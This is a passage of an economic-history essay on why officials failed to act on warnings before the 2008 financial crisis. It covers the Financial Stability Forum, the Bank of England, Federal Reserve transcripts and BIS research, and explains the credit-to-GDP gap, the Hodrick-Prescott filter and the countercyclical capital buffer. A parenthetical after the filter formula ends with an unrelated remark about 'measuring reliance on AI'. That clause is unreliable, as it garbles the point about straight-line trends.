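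Preparing for the failure of a large international bank does not require predicting it, so that excuse does not apply here. Crockett asked what the authorities would do in such a case in September 2000, and Germany's chief bank regulator, Jochen Sanio, said they needed a script. A confidential report in 2001 listed the obstacles, mostly differences between national laws, and recommended that supervisors keep in touch and make contingency plans. In 2005 the secretariat reported progress but said most arrangements remained untested.

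In November 2006 John Gieve, deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed exercises in which officials from a few countries would work through the failure of a particular bank. He later told Blustein that Britain had offered to use the real balance sheets of HSBC or Barclays, hoping the Americans would do the same with Citigroup or Lehman Brothers, which failed less than two years after the proposal. The Americans were not interested, and other members thought the Forum should leave such exercises to specialists.

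### Paris, September 2006

The Forum met on 6 September 2006 for the first time under Mario Draghi, governor of the Bank of Italy. In a fairly perceptive note for the meeting, the secretariat warned that the benign conditions of recent years might be nearing a turning point and presented evidence that American house prices were cooling. Supervisors' stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad scenario, suggested that banks could withstand trouble with their mortgages. But the secretariat cautioned that mortgage lending had changed so much that past patterns were a poor guide to present loans.

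The discussion was calmer than the note. Susan Bies, a governor of the Federal Reserve, accepted that house prices in some parts of the United States were unsustainable, but pointed out that prices were still rising, that many borrowers would not face higher interest rates for another couple of years, and that the job market was strong. Nout Wellink, head of the Dutch central bank, thought that excessive mortgage lending would hurt households but affect the banking system only through its reputation. Members generally agreed that banks had limited exposure to loans they had sold to other investors, though nobody had yet answered Clark's question about where the risk had gone.

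Two people were more worried. Xavier Musca of the French Treasury said that investors were underpricing risk and that nobody understood well how markets were connected. He wanted officials to rehearse a crisis. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that large institutions had risks off their balance sheets equal to about half of what was on them. He wanted larger buffers against losses and better stress tests.

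Members then discussed private equity, China, avian flu, offshore centres and accounting. They also heard from the Institute of International Finance, a lobby group for large banks, which complained about the burden of regulation and wanted a regular dialogue. Almost all members thought the Forum was the wrong place for one, and some worried about setting a precedent. This counts somewhat against the idea that the banks controlled the Forum, although members needed little lobbying to think well of the banks.

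At the end, Ian Macfarlane, the departing governor of Australia's central bank, said that members had identified many concerns over the years but that it was not always clear how useful the discussions had been. The Financial Stability Forum (2006) called the economic outlook "broadly supportive of financial stability" in its press release.

### Frankfurt, March 2007

By the next meeting, on 29 March 2007, about two dozen American mortgage lenders had closed or gone bankrupt, and New Century was about to do the same. The first agenda item was whether these failures threatened the global financial system. Randall Kroszner, another Federal Reserve governor, told the roughly 40 officials present that the trouble was in subprime mortgages with variable rates, which made up only 7 to 8 percent of American mortgages. He said that investors could still trade the securities based on these loans and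 that there was little sign of trouble spreading to other markets.

Bernanke later explained that the size of the subprime market mattered less than who bore the losses. Kroszner's other two points described conditions in March and could not show how the markets would behave if the losses grew.

The minutes record no objection. A former member confirmed this to Blustein anonymously: "Nobody around that table said, 'This is not believable.'" Members kept their views to themselves. Those from other countries had no independent figures on American mortgages, so some deference was natural, but they could have asked what their own banks held. Six months later Callum McCarthy, who chaired Britain's regulator, admitted to the Forum that banks and their supervisors had collectively ignored the banks' off-balance-sheet liabilities.

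The Forum came close to the right diagnosis. Draghi (2007) wrote in *Statement by Mario Draghi*, a report to the IMF's ministerial committee two weeks after the meeting, that the subprime trouble gave some insight into how credit problems could develop when lenders sold their loans on. The main response was modest. The Financial Stability Forum (2007) asked the Joint Forum, a group of banking, insurance and securities supervisors, to consider whether its 2005 paper on the transfer of credit risk was worth updating.

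One discussion in Frankfurt had a more definite result. Michel Prada, France's chief securities regulator, reported that rating agencies increasingly depended on fees for rating complex securities, which gave them a reason to please the sellers. Prada could act on this concern because he chaired the responsible body, the technical committee of the international organisation of securities regulators. By the next meeting, the committee had set up a task force on the problem, but the crisis had already begun.

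### Why discussion led to so little

The Forum's public statements hardly changed from one meeting to the next. In September 2005 it found conditions generally benign but listed developments that could in time strain the markets (Financial Stability Forum, 2005). Six months later, in Sydney, it issued a similar judgement and list (Financial Stability Forum, 2006). The table compares these two statements with the Paris release and, for Frankfurt, with the release and Draghi's report.

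| Meeting | General judgement | Main worries | What firms should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2005 | Conditions generally benign | Low reward for taking risk, complex products, household debt, global imbalances | Test their models for markets in which they cannot sell |
| Sydney, March 2006 | Conditions still benign | Global imbalances, household debt, low reward for taking risk | Make stress tests more comprehensive |
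| Paris, September 2006 | Outlook broadly supportive of stability | Household debt and housing, debt-financed takeovers, complex products, global imbalances | Run stress tests of unlikely but severe events |
| Frankfurt, March 2007 | Economic fundamentals generally good | Subprime lending, transfer of credit risk, hedge funds, debt-financed takeovers | Plan for a longer retreat from risk |

The Forum was right to worry about household debt and complex products, but it did not rank these risks or say what would make any of them urgent. Four times between 2005 and 2007, it encouraged firms to improve their stress tests without setting a deadline or a minimum standard, so a bank that did nothing would have received the same encouragement each time.

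Members also grew tired of the repetition. Officials told Blustein that the meetings were boring and pointless, with everyone checking their watches. Crockett had tried to prevent this by banning prepared statements and having members use first names. The former member who recalled the silence in Frankfurt also described "great defensiveness, and excessive politeness". A regulator who criticized another country's banks could expect questions about their own country's banks at the next meeting.

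The United States, the Forum's most powerful member, wanted it to do little more than talk. Randal Quarles, who attended for the US Treasury, told Blustein that the United States wanted a place for communication rather than commitments, which might limit its freedom of action and annoy Congress. The Bush administration resisted Crockett's efforts to make the Forum more active, and European proposals to monitor hedge funds and rating agencies more closely came to nothing. The United States wanted other countries to undergo FSAPs, but Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was reportedly the firmest opponent of an American one, arguing that the weaknesses of American regulation were already well known.

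American officials were also sincerely optimistic. Laurence Meyer, a former Federal Reserve governor, said he regretted having answered French worries about derivatives by "simply mouthing the words of Greenspan", who argued that market discipline would restrain firms outside the banking system. Crockett recalled that John Taylor of the US Treasury asked whether the Forum could write about things that were going well. Taylor confirmed the conversation but said he had wanted the Forum to cover both successes and problems. From 2003 to 2006 the Federal Reserve's vice chairman, Roger Ferguson, chaired the Forum. Blustein found no sign that Ferguson favoured his own country, but also no sign that he used the position to have its financial system examined more closely.

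The Forum had no formal authority over its members or over the committees that wrote international standards. According to Pagliari, those committees guarded their independence, and after its first three working groups the Forum mostly reported on what other bodies were doing. But its lack of formal power cannot fully explain its inaction, because it had already changed governments' behaviour without such power.

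### The list of offshore centres

One of the Financial Stability Forum's first three working groups studied offshore financial centres, which attract foreign money with low taxes or light regulation. In its *Report of the Working Group on Offshore Centres* (2000), the group said that these centres did not appear to have been a major cause of systemic problems so far, but argued that weak supervision there could still undermine supervision elsewhere. Meyer doubted that the threat deserved so much effort, but European members insisted on naming the worst centres publicly.

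In May 2000 the Financial Stability Forum (2000) ranked 42 jurisdictions in three groups. It based the ranking on a survey of supervisors, so the groups reflected each jurisdiction's reputation more than direct inspection. The 25 jurisdictions in the lowest group included the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama. The Forum's working group had warned that, in extreme cases, rich countries could restrict or prohibit financial dealings with problematic centres.

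The centres protested, but many then acted quickly. The Bahamas hired former American and British officials to improve its regulation. By March 2005 the IMF had assessed 39 of the 42 jurisdictions. The Financial Stability Forum withdrew the list in *FSF announces a new process to promote further improvements* (2005), noting significant reforms in many centres and continuing problems in several.

The Forum was only partly responsible for this result. Buerkle (2000), in *Havens See Benefits In Tough New Rules*, described a wider campaign in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) was also putting pressure on offshore centres. Even so, the Forum's rough list, backed by a threat, had more effect than its years of careful discussion about housing and credit risk. The threat came from the Forum's members, who controlled access to the world's largest financial markets.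 They were willing to use it against the Bahamas but would not have used it against the United States.

### After the crisis broke

In September 2007 the US Treasury changed its mind about the Forum. European politicians were blaming American finance for the turmoil, and Treasury officials hoped to deflect the blame by proposing an international plan of action. The G7 asked the Forum to draft one. According to *Financial Stability Forum meets in New York* (Langton, 2007), members at that month's meeting still agreed that the underlying credit problems affected only a small proportion of credit instruments. But they set up a small working group of central bankers and regulators under Draghi, leaving out finance ministries to avoid political arguments.

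In April 2008 this group produced 67 recommendations on bank capital, credit ratings, supervision and other matters. Many were vague, but they often said which body should act and by when. The group also admitted that public authorities had recognised some of the weaknesses but failed to act effectively. The Forum had gained no new legal powers since the Frankfurt meeting, but with the G7 governments behind it, it could tell the standard-setting committees what to work on.

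The plan came too late to help much in 2008. It included Gieve's proposal that supervisors prepare together for the failure of the largest international firms, but they had until the end of the year to hold the first meetings. Lehman collapsed in September, two weeks before the Forum was due to meet in Amsterdam on the 29th. So many members stayed at home to deal with failing banks that Draghi had to cut the meeting short. Kathleen Casey, an American securities regulator, landed in Amsterdam, read that others had cancelled, and flew back to Washington.

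The absentees had good reason to stay away, since they were running the rescues at home. But the Forum consisted of little besides these officials, so a crisis that required countries to coordinate also made it hard for the Forum to meet. On the same day, Ireland guaranteed all its banks' liabilities without consulting other governments, which feared they would have to do the same. Senior officials still kept in touch by telephone, and the IMF and the Forum held a joint meeting in Washington on 9 October (IMF, 2008).

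Blustein defends the Forum in part, arguing that it did not cause the crisis and that nearly every other official body made much the same errors. The leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes the main emerging economies, first met on the crisis in November 2008, and Pagliari found that their recommendations largely followed the Forum's report from that April. In 2009 the G20 leaders replaced the Forum with the Financial Stability Board, which has more members and a broader mandate.

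The report's influence counts strongly in the Forum's favour. The shared errors are a weaker excuse, because governments created the Forum to combine knowledge that its members held separately. Those members came from the same central banks, ministries and regulators that were misjudging the risks at home, so their twice-yearly meetings mostly confirmed what they already believed.

Svein Andresen, secretary general of both the Forum and its successor, was harsher. According to the Risk.net article *FSB's predecessor 'failed miserably' ahead of crisis*, he said the Forum had "failed miserably" in its duty to address known vulnerabilities, including complex securitisations and the difficulty of winding up large financial firms. His verdict is hard to dispute on winding up large firms, which members had discussed since 2000. They could have rehearsed a bank failure without agreeing on whether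 one was likely.

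## What central banks and the Bank for International Settlements saw

Central banks had far more ways to gather and use information than the Forum did. Many published a financial stability report once or twice a year. Their dealers traded with commercial banks daily and passed on what they heard, which central bankers call market intelligence. Staff economists briefed the committees that set interest rates, and some central banks also supervised banks. The Bank of England did not supervise banks, because that was the job of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), but it hoped to influence them by publishing its analysis.

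### The Bank of England's six vulnerabilities

In July 2006 the Bank of England redesigned its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* to set out the main risks more clearly. John Gieve, who proposed crisis exercises to the Forum later that year, chaired the internal board that oversaw it. In the July report, staff distinguished vulnerabilities from possible triggers, such as avian flu or a jump in oil prices. They named six vulnerabilities and kept the same six in the next report, in April 2007.

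| Vulnerability | Change by April 2007 | What the Bank could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors asking little reward for taking risk | Increased | Warn investors (its interest rate served the inflation target) |
| Rising company debts | Increased | Warn lenders and work with the FSA on their stress tests |
| Large international banks and securities firms | Slightly greater impact | Plan for a failure with other authorities (13 of the 16 firms were foreign) |
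| Dependence on payment and settlement systems | Slightly greater impact | Oversee payment systems |
| Imbalances between major economies | Slightly less likely | Support the IMF's talks with the countries concerned |
| British household debt | Slightly more likely | Publish research on borrowers and warn lenders |

The Bank had its most direct role in payment systems, but the crisis did not start there. It could also lend to banks that ran short of cash, and in May 2006 it had increased the number of firms that could get sterling from it directly, from about 20 to over 50.

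Bank staff came close to describing how the crisis would spread. In July 2006 they noted that British banks increasingly depended on wholesale funding, money borrowed from investors and other financial firms instead of ordinary depositors. They also noted that many investors held similar assets that would be hard to sell quickly, and that risks banks thought they had passed on could return to them. In April 2007 they added that lenders who sell their loans have less reason to check the borrowers. They also explained that firms kept buying assets they thought were overpriced because a firm that stopped while its rivals carried on would lose profits and market share.

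Even so, the Bank called the financial system "highly resilient" in April 2007. Gieve had taken a similar line four months earlier in a speech, *Pricing for perfection* (2006). Part of the evidence was that investors charged very little to insure against the default of a large British bank. The Bank was therefore relying partly on the same kind of prices that it distrusted, since the first vulnerability on its list was that investors were charging too little for risk.

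Readers could take almost any message from such a report. The NZ Herald ran a story that called it a "stark warning".

Mervyn King, the Bank of England's governor, later blamed the Bank's lack of powers. In *Monetary policy developments*, King (2009) complained that the Bank could do no more than "issue sermons or organise burials", and said that warnings rarely work on people who are making large profits. His point was reasonable, but he had an interest in making it, since he had sat on the board that oversaw the reports. The Bank also needed no legal authority to write a gloomier summary. In the same speech, King said that banks had entered the crisis with too little capital and historically low holdings of liquid assets (cash and things they could quickly sell). But in April 2007 the Bank had pointed out that banks' capital was well above the required minimum.

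The FSA, which had powers over individual banks, was no more alarmed. Its *Financial Risk Outlook 2006* noted that investors were demanding unusually little compensation for credit risk, but its central expectation was that the economy and financial system would remain stable. If the government had given the FSA's powers to the Bank in 2006, the Bank would probably have used them in much the same way.

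### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, meets eight times a year. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of these meetings after five years, so researchers can read what officials said before anyone knew the outcome.

In *What Were They Thinking?*, Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) counted words in the committee's transcripts for 2003–07. Members usually used inflation-related terms hundreds of times per meeting, but they rarely mentioned subprime mortgages or the new credit securities until 2007. The comparison is a little unfair, because the committee's main job was to set interest rates, and the Federal Reserve had about 2,500 other staff supervising banks. But the Federal Reserve listed containing systemic risk among its duties.

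In June 2005 the committee discussed housing at length, starting with five staff presentations. Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, compared house prices with rents and thought that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent. Richard Peach of the New York Fed thought that ordinary economic causes could explain the prices. Another economist, Andreas Lehnert, argued that mortgages had become safer because rising prices had given borrowers a larger stake in their homes. But if Gallin was right and prices fell, those stakes would shrink.

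The members were divided too. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed suggested, "just for the hell of it", that property was too cheap. Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed worried about prices in parts of Florida, and said his supervisors saw "an accident waiting to happen". Susan Bies, who later spoke calmly at the Forum's Paris meeting, reported that adjustable-rate loans had risen from 16 to 50 percent of new mortgages in a year. She asked how supervisors could fault a bank for making risky loans if it then sold them. Mark Olson, another governor, wondered whether the buyers of the loans might be the last to recognise the risk. By the end of the second day, however, Bies said she was not overly concerned, because banks had record profits and capital.

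In December 2006 Bies warned that many privately issued mortgage securities were riskier than investors had assumed. Bernanke, who had become chairman that year, summed up the general view as a two-track economy, with housing and car-making weak and the rest doing well. He said that even if housing got into trouble, the weak track made up only about 15 percent of the economy. That figure did not include the banks and investors that had lent against houses.

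The committee had faced a similar problem in September 1998, when the New York Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed enormous sums. A staff member told the committee that the fund had $1.45 trillion of positions off its balance sheet, and asked how its financing had grown so big without anybody realising. Laurence Meyer, then a governor, said reporters had known more about the fund than he did, and that the committee should study the episode. From 1999 to 2006, members mentioned the fund at meetings only twice, both times in passing.

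Golub and colleagues considered several explanations for this lack of interest. They found no evidence that financial firms had captured the officials, though they admitted that public documents were unlikely to contain any. Free-market ideology explained only part of it, since Greenspan himself had warned in 2005 that the failure of a leading derivatives dealer could spread losses to others. They put more weight on officials' shared belief that the Federal Reserve could limit the damage after a crash, and on organisational routines that limited the effect of dissenting remarks.

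In *Seeing Like the Fed*, Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) studied how Federal Reserve officials made sense of what they heard. In the working-paper version, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, they applied topic modelling, a statistical method that sorts text into themes by finding words that tend to occur together, to the Federal Open Market Committee's transcripts for 2000–2008. They then read the transcripts closely. Macroeconomics dominated the conversation throughout. Members discussed the housing market, subprime loans and mortgage securities separately, and never connected them to explain how foreclosures could threaten the wider economy. They also tended to interpret uncomfortable facts favourably, a habit that sociologists call positive asymmetry.

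Fligstein and colleagues blame macroeconomic theory for making these connections hard to see. The meetings of 2005 and 2006 fit this explanation well. But the economists at the BIS, who worried most about credit, were also macroeconomists, so the problem may have been the particular theory the Federal Reserve preferred.

### The case from Basel

William White and Claudio Borio of the BIS presented *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (Borio and White, 2004) to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2003, two years before Rajan spoke there. Most central bankers believed they could best support the economy by keeping consumer prices stable. Borio and White agreed that low inflation was valuable, but argued that it could let a dangerous credit boom go on for longer.

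Their reasoning starts with a central bank that responds only to inflation. If inflation stays low during a boom, the bank has no reason to raise interest rates. Credit remains cheap, and people borrow to buy houses and shares, whose prices rise. These assets serve as collateral for larger loans, which push prices up further. In the decades after the Second World War, governments restricted lending tightly enough to keep such booms small. In the 1970s and 1980s, inflation often forced central banks to raise rates. After governments freed the financial markets and central banks brought inflation under control, neither lending restrictions nor rate rises forced by inflation reliably restrained booms.

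White (2006), in *Is price stability enough?*, wrote that rising productivity and the entry of China and India into world trade had held down the prices of goods. To keep inflation from falling below their targets, central banks set interest rates lower than they otherwise would have. White thought they should sometimes accept slightly falling prices instead. He pointed out that inflation had also been low, and credit and asset prices had grown quickly, before the American depression of the 1930s, Japan's long slump and the Asian crisis of the late 1990s.

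White wanted central banks to "lean" against a boom by raising interest rates earlier than inflation alone would justify. He thought they should do this when credit and asset prices were both rising fast and spending patterns had become unusual, for example because households were saving very little. He also suggested that policymakers be required to explain publicly why they were not responding to such signs. Borio and Philip Lowe had already found in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability* (2002) that rapid credit growth combined with large rises in asset prices seemed to make financial instability more likely. The credit-to-GDP gap grew out of this research.

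White was less sure how the boom would end, and thought it could lead to inflation or deflation. Even he, the best-known critic of the boom, did not foresee how weak the banks were. In April 2006 he wrote that by most indicators the financial institutions of most industrial countries were very healthy, although he warned that the system was so opaque that nobody could tell who ultimately bore the risks.

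### Leaning or cleaning up

Greenspan preferred to let a bubble run its course and then deal with the consequences. Central bankers could rarely be sure that a bubble existed, because high prices might have good causes, as Peach thought in 2005. Even if they were sure, stopping it might require very high interest rates, which would hurt people who had no part in the speculation. The Federal Reserve had cut rates sharply after internet shares fell, and Greenspan tentatively concluded in 2004 that the strategy had worked. Bernanke had argued in academic papers with Mark Gertler that central banks should target inflation and not try to correct asset prices.

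The two camps differed over how much a crisis would cost. Suppose that leaning costs 0.5 percent of GDP a year and lowers the yearly chance of a crisis from 5 to 3 percent. If a crisis costs 10 percent of GDP, leaning saves an average of 0.2 percent a year, which is less than it costs. If a crisis costs 40 percent, leaning saves 0.8 percent a year and is worth doing. Greenspan's confidence in cleaning up afterwards amounted to a belief that crises would cost little. Borio and White cited estimates that banking crises often cost more than 10 percent of GDP.

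The crisis weakened the case that central banks could easily clean up after a crash. The Bank of England cut its interest rate by four percentage points in four months, almost to zero, and began buying £125 billion of assets. Even so, according to King, by June 2009 output had fallen by around 3 percent in Britain and the United States since the previous autumn, and by more in Germany and Japan. The United States had lost over 5 million jobs in less than a year. White had warned in 2006 that if central banks cut rates more in each slump than they raised them in each boom, rates would eventually reach zero, where monetary policy has much less power.

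This does not prove that leaning would have worked. The Federal Reserve began raising its rate in June 2004, because of inflation, and continued for two years. Yet sales of collateralised debt obligations, securities often built from risky slices of mortgage pools, nearly doubled in 2005 and again in 2006, according to Golub and colleagues. A supporter of leaning could reply that the increases started too late and from only 1 percent. King, who had to run monetary policy, still rejected leaning after the crisis. In the five years before it, British growth had been close to normal and inflation had differed from its target by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so he thought higher rates would have reduced employment without making banks much safer.

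The strongest objection to the Federal Reserve's position is that the argument against using interest rates, that they are too blunt, didn't justify rejecting a more precise tool. Stricter mortgage rules would have affected mortgage lending without harming the rest of the economy. At the June 2005 meeting, members considered using the Federal Reserve's regulatory powers but largely dismissed this as undesirable or unnecessary.

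### Why the warnings had little effect

The BIS made its warnings public, and Martin Wolf wrote about White's paper in the *Financial Times* in May 2006, as the History News Network noted at the time. But a central banker convinced by the paper would still have had trouble using it. White could show that household debts and house prices were at record levels in many countries, but he had no agreed measure of how high was too high. He admitted that reliably identifying dangerous imbalances would not be easy.

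He also could not say when trouble would come. Four years passed between the Jackson Hole paper and the first serious market trouble in August 2007. A central bank that had followed the paper's advice immediately would have spent those years defending higher interest rates while nothing bad happened.

Each quiet year seemed to make the pessimists' warnings less credible, even though debts were still growing. In its *Financial Stability Review* of September 2006, the Reserve Bank of Australia recalled that some people had feared a year earlier that tighter monetary policy would cause abrupt falls in markets. This had not happened, and the bank called the previous six months "broadly reassuring". In July 2006, the Bank of England noted that short bouts of turbulence had, if anything, strengthened people's belief that the system was stable.

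Gaps in official mandates also mattered. The BIS could publish research but had no authority over any bank. In Britain, the Bank of England, the FSA and the Treasury shared responsibility under a memorandum. The US Congress had made the Federal Reserve an "umbrella" regulator, but its supervision covered only companies that owned banks. It shared the regulation of banks with two other agencies and had no authority to supervise Lehman Brothers.

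Even with a better indicator and a clearer mandate, the Federal Reserve might not have acted. Greenspan and Bernanke understood the case for raising interest rates to restrain credit and asset-price booms, but thought it was mistaken. A central bank has little reason to act even on a warning it believes if it expects to contain the damage easily after a bust.

### What could have been foreseen

Greenspan argued in 2010 that neither regulators nor economists can predict the timing of crises, so authorities should have the means to soften them. He was right about timing, but the weakness in banks' funding was visible beforehand. In a report published fourteen months before Northern Rock ran into trouble, the Bank of England described British banks' growing dependence on wholesale funding and said regulators might need to reconsider how much liquidity they required of banks. The authorities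 were still examining the question in April 2007.

The defence is more convincing for the size of the crisis. According to a blog at the trade publisher ICIS, the Bank of England said after the trouble began that a correction in the price of risk had been "long anticipated", but that its scale and breadth had surprised the authorities. In 2006, Bank staff thought that even an extreme combination of shocks would do little more than wipe out a year of banking profits and use up some capital.

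The people who gave warnings also look more accurate in hindsight than they were, because their false alarms are easy to forget. Of the six vulnerabilities the Bank of England identified, underpriced risk and the large international firms were central to the crisis. Household and company debt mattered to varying degrees. The feared sudden unwinding of global imbalances did not happen, and payment systems did not cause the crisis. The Bank also expected problems in corporate credit to be more serious than those in subprime mortgages. White raised the possibility of rising inflation and compared Asia with Japan in the late 1980s, but the crisis came from neither inflation nor Asia.

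This count is rough because it leaves out warnings from years when no crisis followed, which researchers miss when they start from 2008 and look back for its causes. But warnings that are right about a third of the time can still be useful if the precautions are cheap. Holding more liquid assets, for example, would have made banks safer against several of the six vulnerabilities, whichever caused trouble first.

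## Indicators of a slow build-up

White's warnings lacked an agreed measure of how much debt was too much. An early-warning indicator supplies one by comparing a statistic that tends to move well before a crisis with a threshold. The IMF (2009) observed in a magazine article on early-warning systems that the vulnerability behind a crisis is often a bubble in credit or asset prices. An indicator of a slow build-up measures that vulnerability rather than the event that triggers the crisis.

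The best-known example is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and that ratio's long-run trend. Borio and Lowe tested it at the BIS in 2002. In 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules on bank capital, adopted it as a guide in its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer*.

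### Hits and false alarms

Designing an indicator requires choosing a series, a trend, a threshold and a horizon. Borio and Lowe used the ratio of credit to GDP as one of their series. They measured it against a trend because credit grows faster than the economy for decades as a financial system develops, so every country would eventually exceed a fixed limit. The threshold is how far the ratio must rise above its trend to count as a signal, and the horizon is the time within which a crisis must follow for the signal to count as correct.

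The designer then compares the signals with the historical record. A signal followed by a crisis within the horizon is a hit, a signal without a crisis is a false alarm, and a crisis without a signal is a miss. Borio and Lowe used annual data for 34 countries from 1960 to 1999 and took their 38 crises from a list compiled by other researchers. They calculated each year's trend only from figures up to that year, so the indicator used only information that an official would have had at the time.

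| Signal, with a horizon of one year | Share of crises caught | False alarms, as share of quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Credit gap above 4 points | 79% | about 18% |
| Credit gap above 10 points | 37% | about 7% |
| Credit growth above 8% in a year, after inflation | 74% | about 35% |
| Credit gap above 4 points and share prices 40% above trend | 42% | about 5% |

The gap did much better than a single year's credit growth, which produced about twice as many false alarms for a similar number of hits. This supports the idea that the danger comes from debt accumulated over several years. Adding share prices removed most of the false alarms but also almost half of the hits. Borio and Lowe would have preferred property prices, but too few countries had long enough records.

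Extending the horizon from one year to three improved the results. The combined signal caught 55 percent of crises and gave fewer false alarms, because many of the warnings that counted as false at one year were followed by a crisis within three.

The best threshold depends on how the signal will be used, so no statistical test can settle it. Borio and Lowe thought bank supervisors could tolerate more false alarms than a central bank. A central bank would be heavily criticized for raising interest rates to stop a harmless boom, while a supervisor might draw less criticism for tightening standards unnecessarily.

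An indicator's score also depends on the list of crises it is tested against. The list Borio and Lowe used left out the American and British banking troubles of the early 1990s because those troubles did not involve significant bank failures. Borio and Lowe regretted the omission because the troubles had done considerable economic damage.

### How often an alarm is right

Because crises are rare, even an indicator that catches three-quarters of them can give mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crisis follows 4 percent of yearly readings, and that an indicator catches 75 percent of crises and gives a false alarm in 15 percent of quiet years. In 1,000 yearly readings from different countries, 40 precede a crisis, and the indicator catches 30 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 144 of the 960 quiet years. Of the 174 alarms, 30 are right, or about 17 percent.

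About five in six alarms are therefore not followed by a crisis. The alarm is still informative, because a crisis follows only 10 of the 826 readings that don't trigger it, or about 1 percent.

Catching more crises would make the alarms only a little more reliable. If the indicator caught all 40 with the same rate of false alarms, 22 percent of its alarms would be correct. Halving the false alarms while still catching 30 crises would raise the figure to 29 percent. But the usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold, which also makes the indicator miss more crises.

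The Basel Committee used the credit-to-GDP gap to guide a mild precaution, having banks hold a little more capital. A warning from the gap is a poor reason for a stronger measure such as halting mortgage lending.

### From the gap to a capital requirement

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up while credit is growing excessively. When the boom ends, the authorities release it, and banks can use it to absorb losses without cutting their lending. Building up the buffer may also slow the boom, but this is a side benefit.

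Researchers at the BIS compared several possible guides for the buffer and found that the credit-to-GDP gap performed best. Property and share prices rose before crises but often started falling well before banks got into trouble, so regulators following them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits gave a good signal in the United States and Britain before 2007 but a poor one in most other cases. The absence of loan losses could not distinguish a mild upswing from a dangerous boom. Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, worked well before 2007 but would have indicated that the American recession of 2001 was worse than the banking troubles of around 1990.

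The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted the broadest possible measure of credit to households and businesses, including bonds and loans from abroad. Banks can suffer from a boom that other lenders financed, and a narrow measure would encourage lending to shift into forms it didn't count. The measure leaves out government debt, which tends to fall in good times, and lending between financial firms. The second omission matters because dependence on such lending helped bring down Northern Rock and Lehman. A country could have a modest credit-to-GDP gap even if its banks would fail within days of losing their short-term funding.

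To find the trend, the Committee uses the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in macroeconomics. If y is the actual ratio in each quarter and t is the trend, the filter picks the values of t that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − tᵢ)² + λ Σ [(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) − (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)]²

The first part is a penalty for trend values far from the data. The second is a penalty for bends in the trend, that is, for changes in how much it rises from one quarter to the next. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily bends count. At zero the trend simply copies the data, and as λ grows the trend approaches a straight line. (A series that rises in a straight line never shows a gap, however high it goes, which is a problem for measuring reliance on AI.)

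Economists set λ to 1,600 for ordinary business cycles in quarterly data. The Committee uses 400,000 because credit booms and busts last much longer. If the ratio were 100, 101 and 105 in three successive quarters, a trend that matched the data exactly would bend by 3 points, for a penalty of 3² × 400,000, or 3.6 million. The best straight line through the same figures misses them slightly, for a penalty of 1.5. The trend therefore hardly reacts to a few quarters of fast lending and bends only over many years.

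The filter is also "one-sided": each quarter's trend uses only the data available up to that quarter. A simple rule then converts the gap into a guide for the buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Up to a gap of 2 points the guide is zero. From 10 points it is 2.5 percent, and in between it rises in a straight line:

Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

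A credit-to-GDP gap of 6 percentage points gives a countercyclical capital buffer of 1.25 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with £200 billion of those assets would then need an extra £2.5 billion of capital.

The Committee chose the lower threshold so that the guide would start signalling at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks get up to a year to raise the capital. It chose the upper threshold so that the buffer would have reached its maximum before the worst past crises. The Committee's figures for Britain show how this would have worked.

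| Britain | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | 120.2 | 120.4 | −0.2 | 0% |
| Third quarter of 2004 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| First quarter of 2006 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| Third quarter of 2006 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| Third quarter of 2007 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| First quarter of 2009 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

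The guide would have switched on three years before Northern Rock needed rescuing in September 2007, but would have reached its maximum only one year before. If banks had been given a full year's notice, they would have had to meet the full requirement just as the crisis began.

The Committee never intended the guide to work automatically. According to *Crisis Aftermath*, it explained at the drafting stage that a strict rule would require confidence that the chosen variables never gave false signals, and that such confidence "will not be possible". National authorities must calculate and publish the guide, but they can set a different buffer if they explain why.

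### Would it have worked before 2008?

The British figures are weak evidence that the rule would have helped, because the Committee already knew about the crisis when it chose the thresholds. A fairer test is to set the thresholds using older data and then apply them to later years. Borio and Drehmann (2009) did this in *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, and judged the indicators fairly successful at signalling trouble in several banking systems, including the American one.

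A preliminary version of Borio and Drehmann's test, which covered events up to October 2008, shows how much the results depend on the definition of a crisis. They set their thresholds on data for 18 rich countries up to 2003. The indicator gave a signal for a country if its credit gap exceeded 6 points and either property prices were more than 15 percent above trend or share prices were more than 60 percent above trend. If a crisis meant that more than one large bank had failed or needed emergency support, three countries had one, and the indicator caught the United States and Britain but missed Belgium. If it meant that the government had bought bank assets, injected capital or extended its guarantees beyond household deposits, 14 countries had one, and the indicator caught nine.

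Under the broader definition, the only false alarms were for Denmark, where one bank had already failed, and New Zealand. The misses included Germany and Switzerland, whose banks had lost money on American assets without a boom at home. In the Basel Committee's later figures, German credit was about 11 points below its trend in the year before the crisis. An indicator based on one country's borrowing cannot detect risks that its banks have taken abroad.

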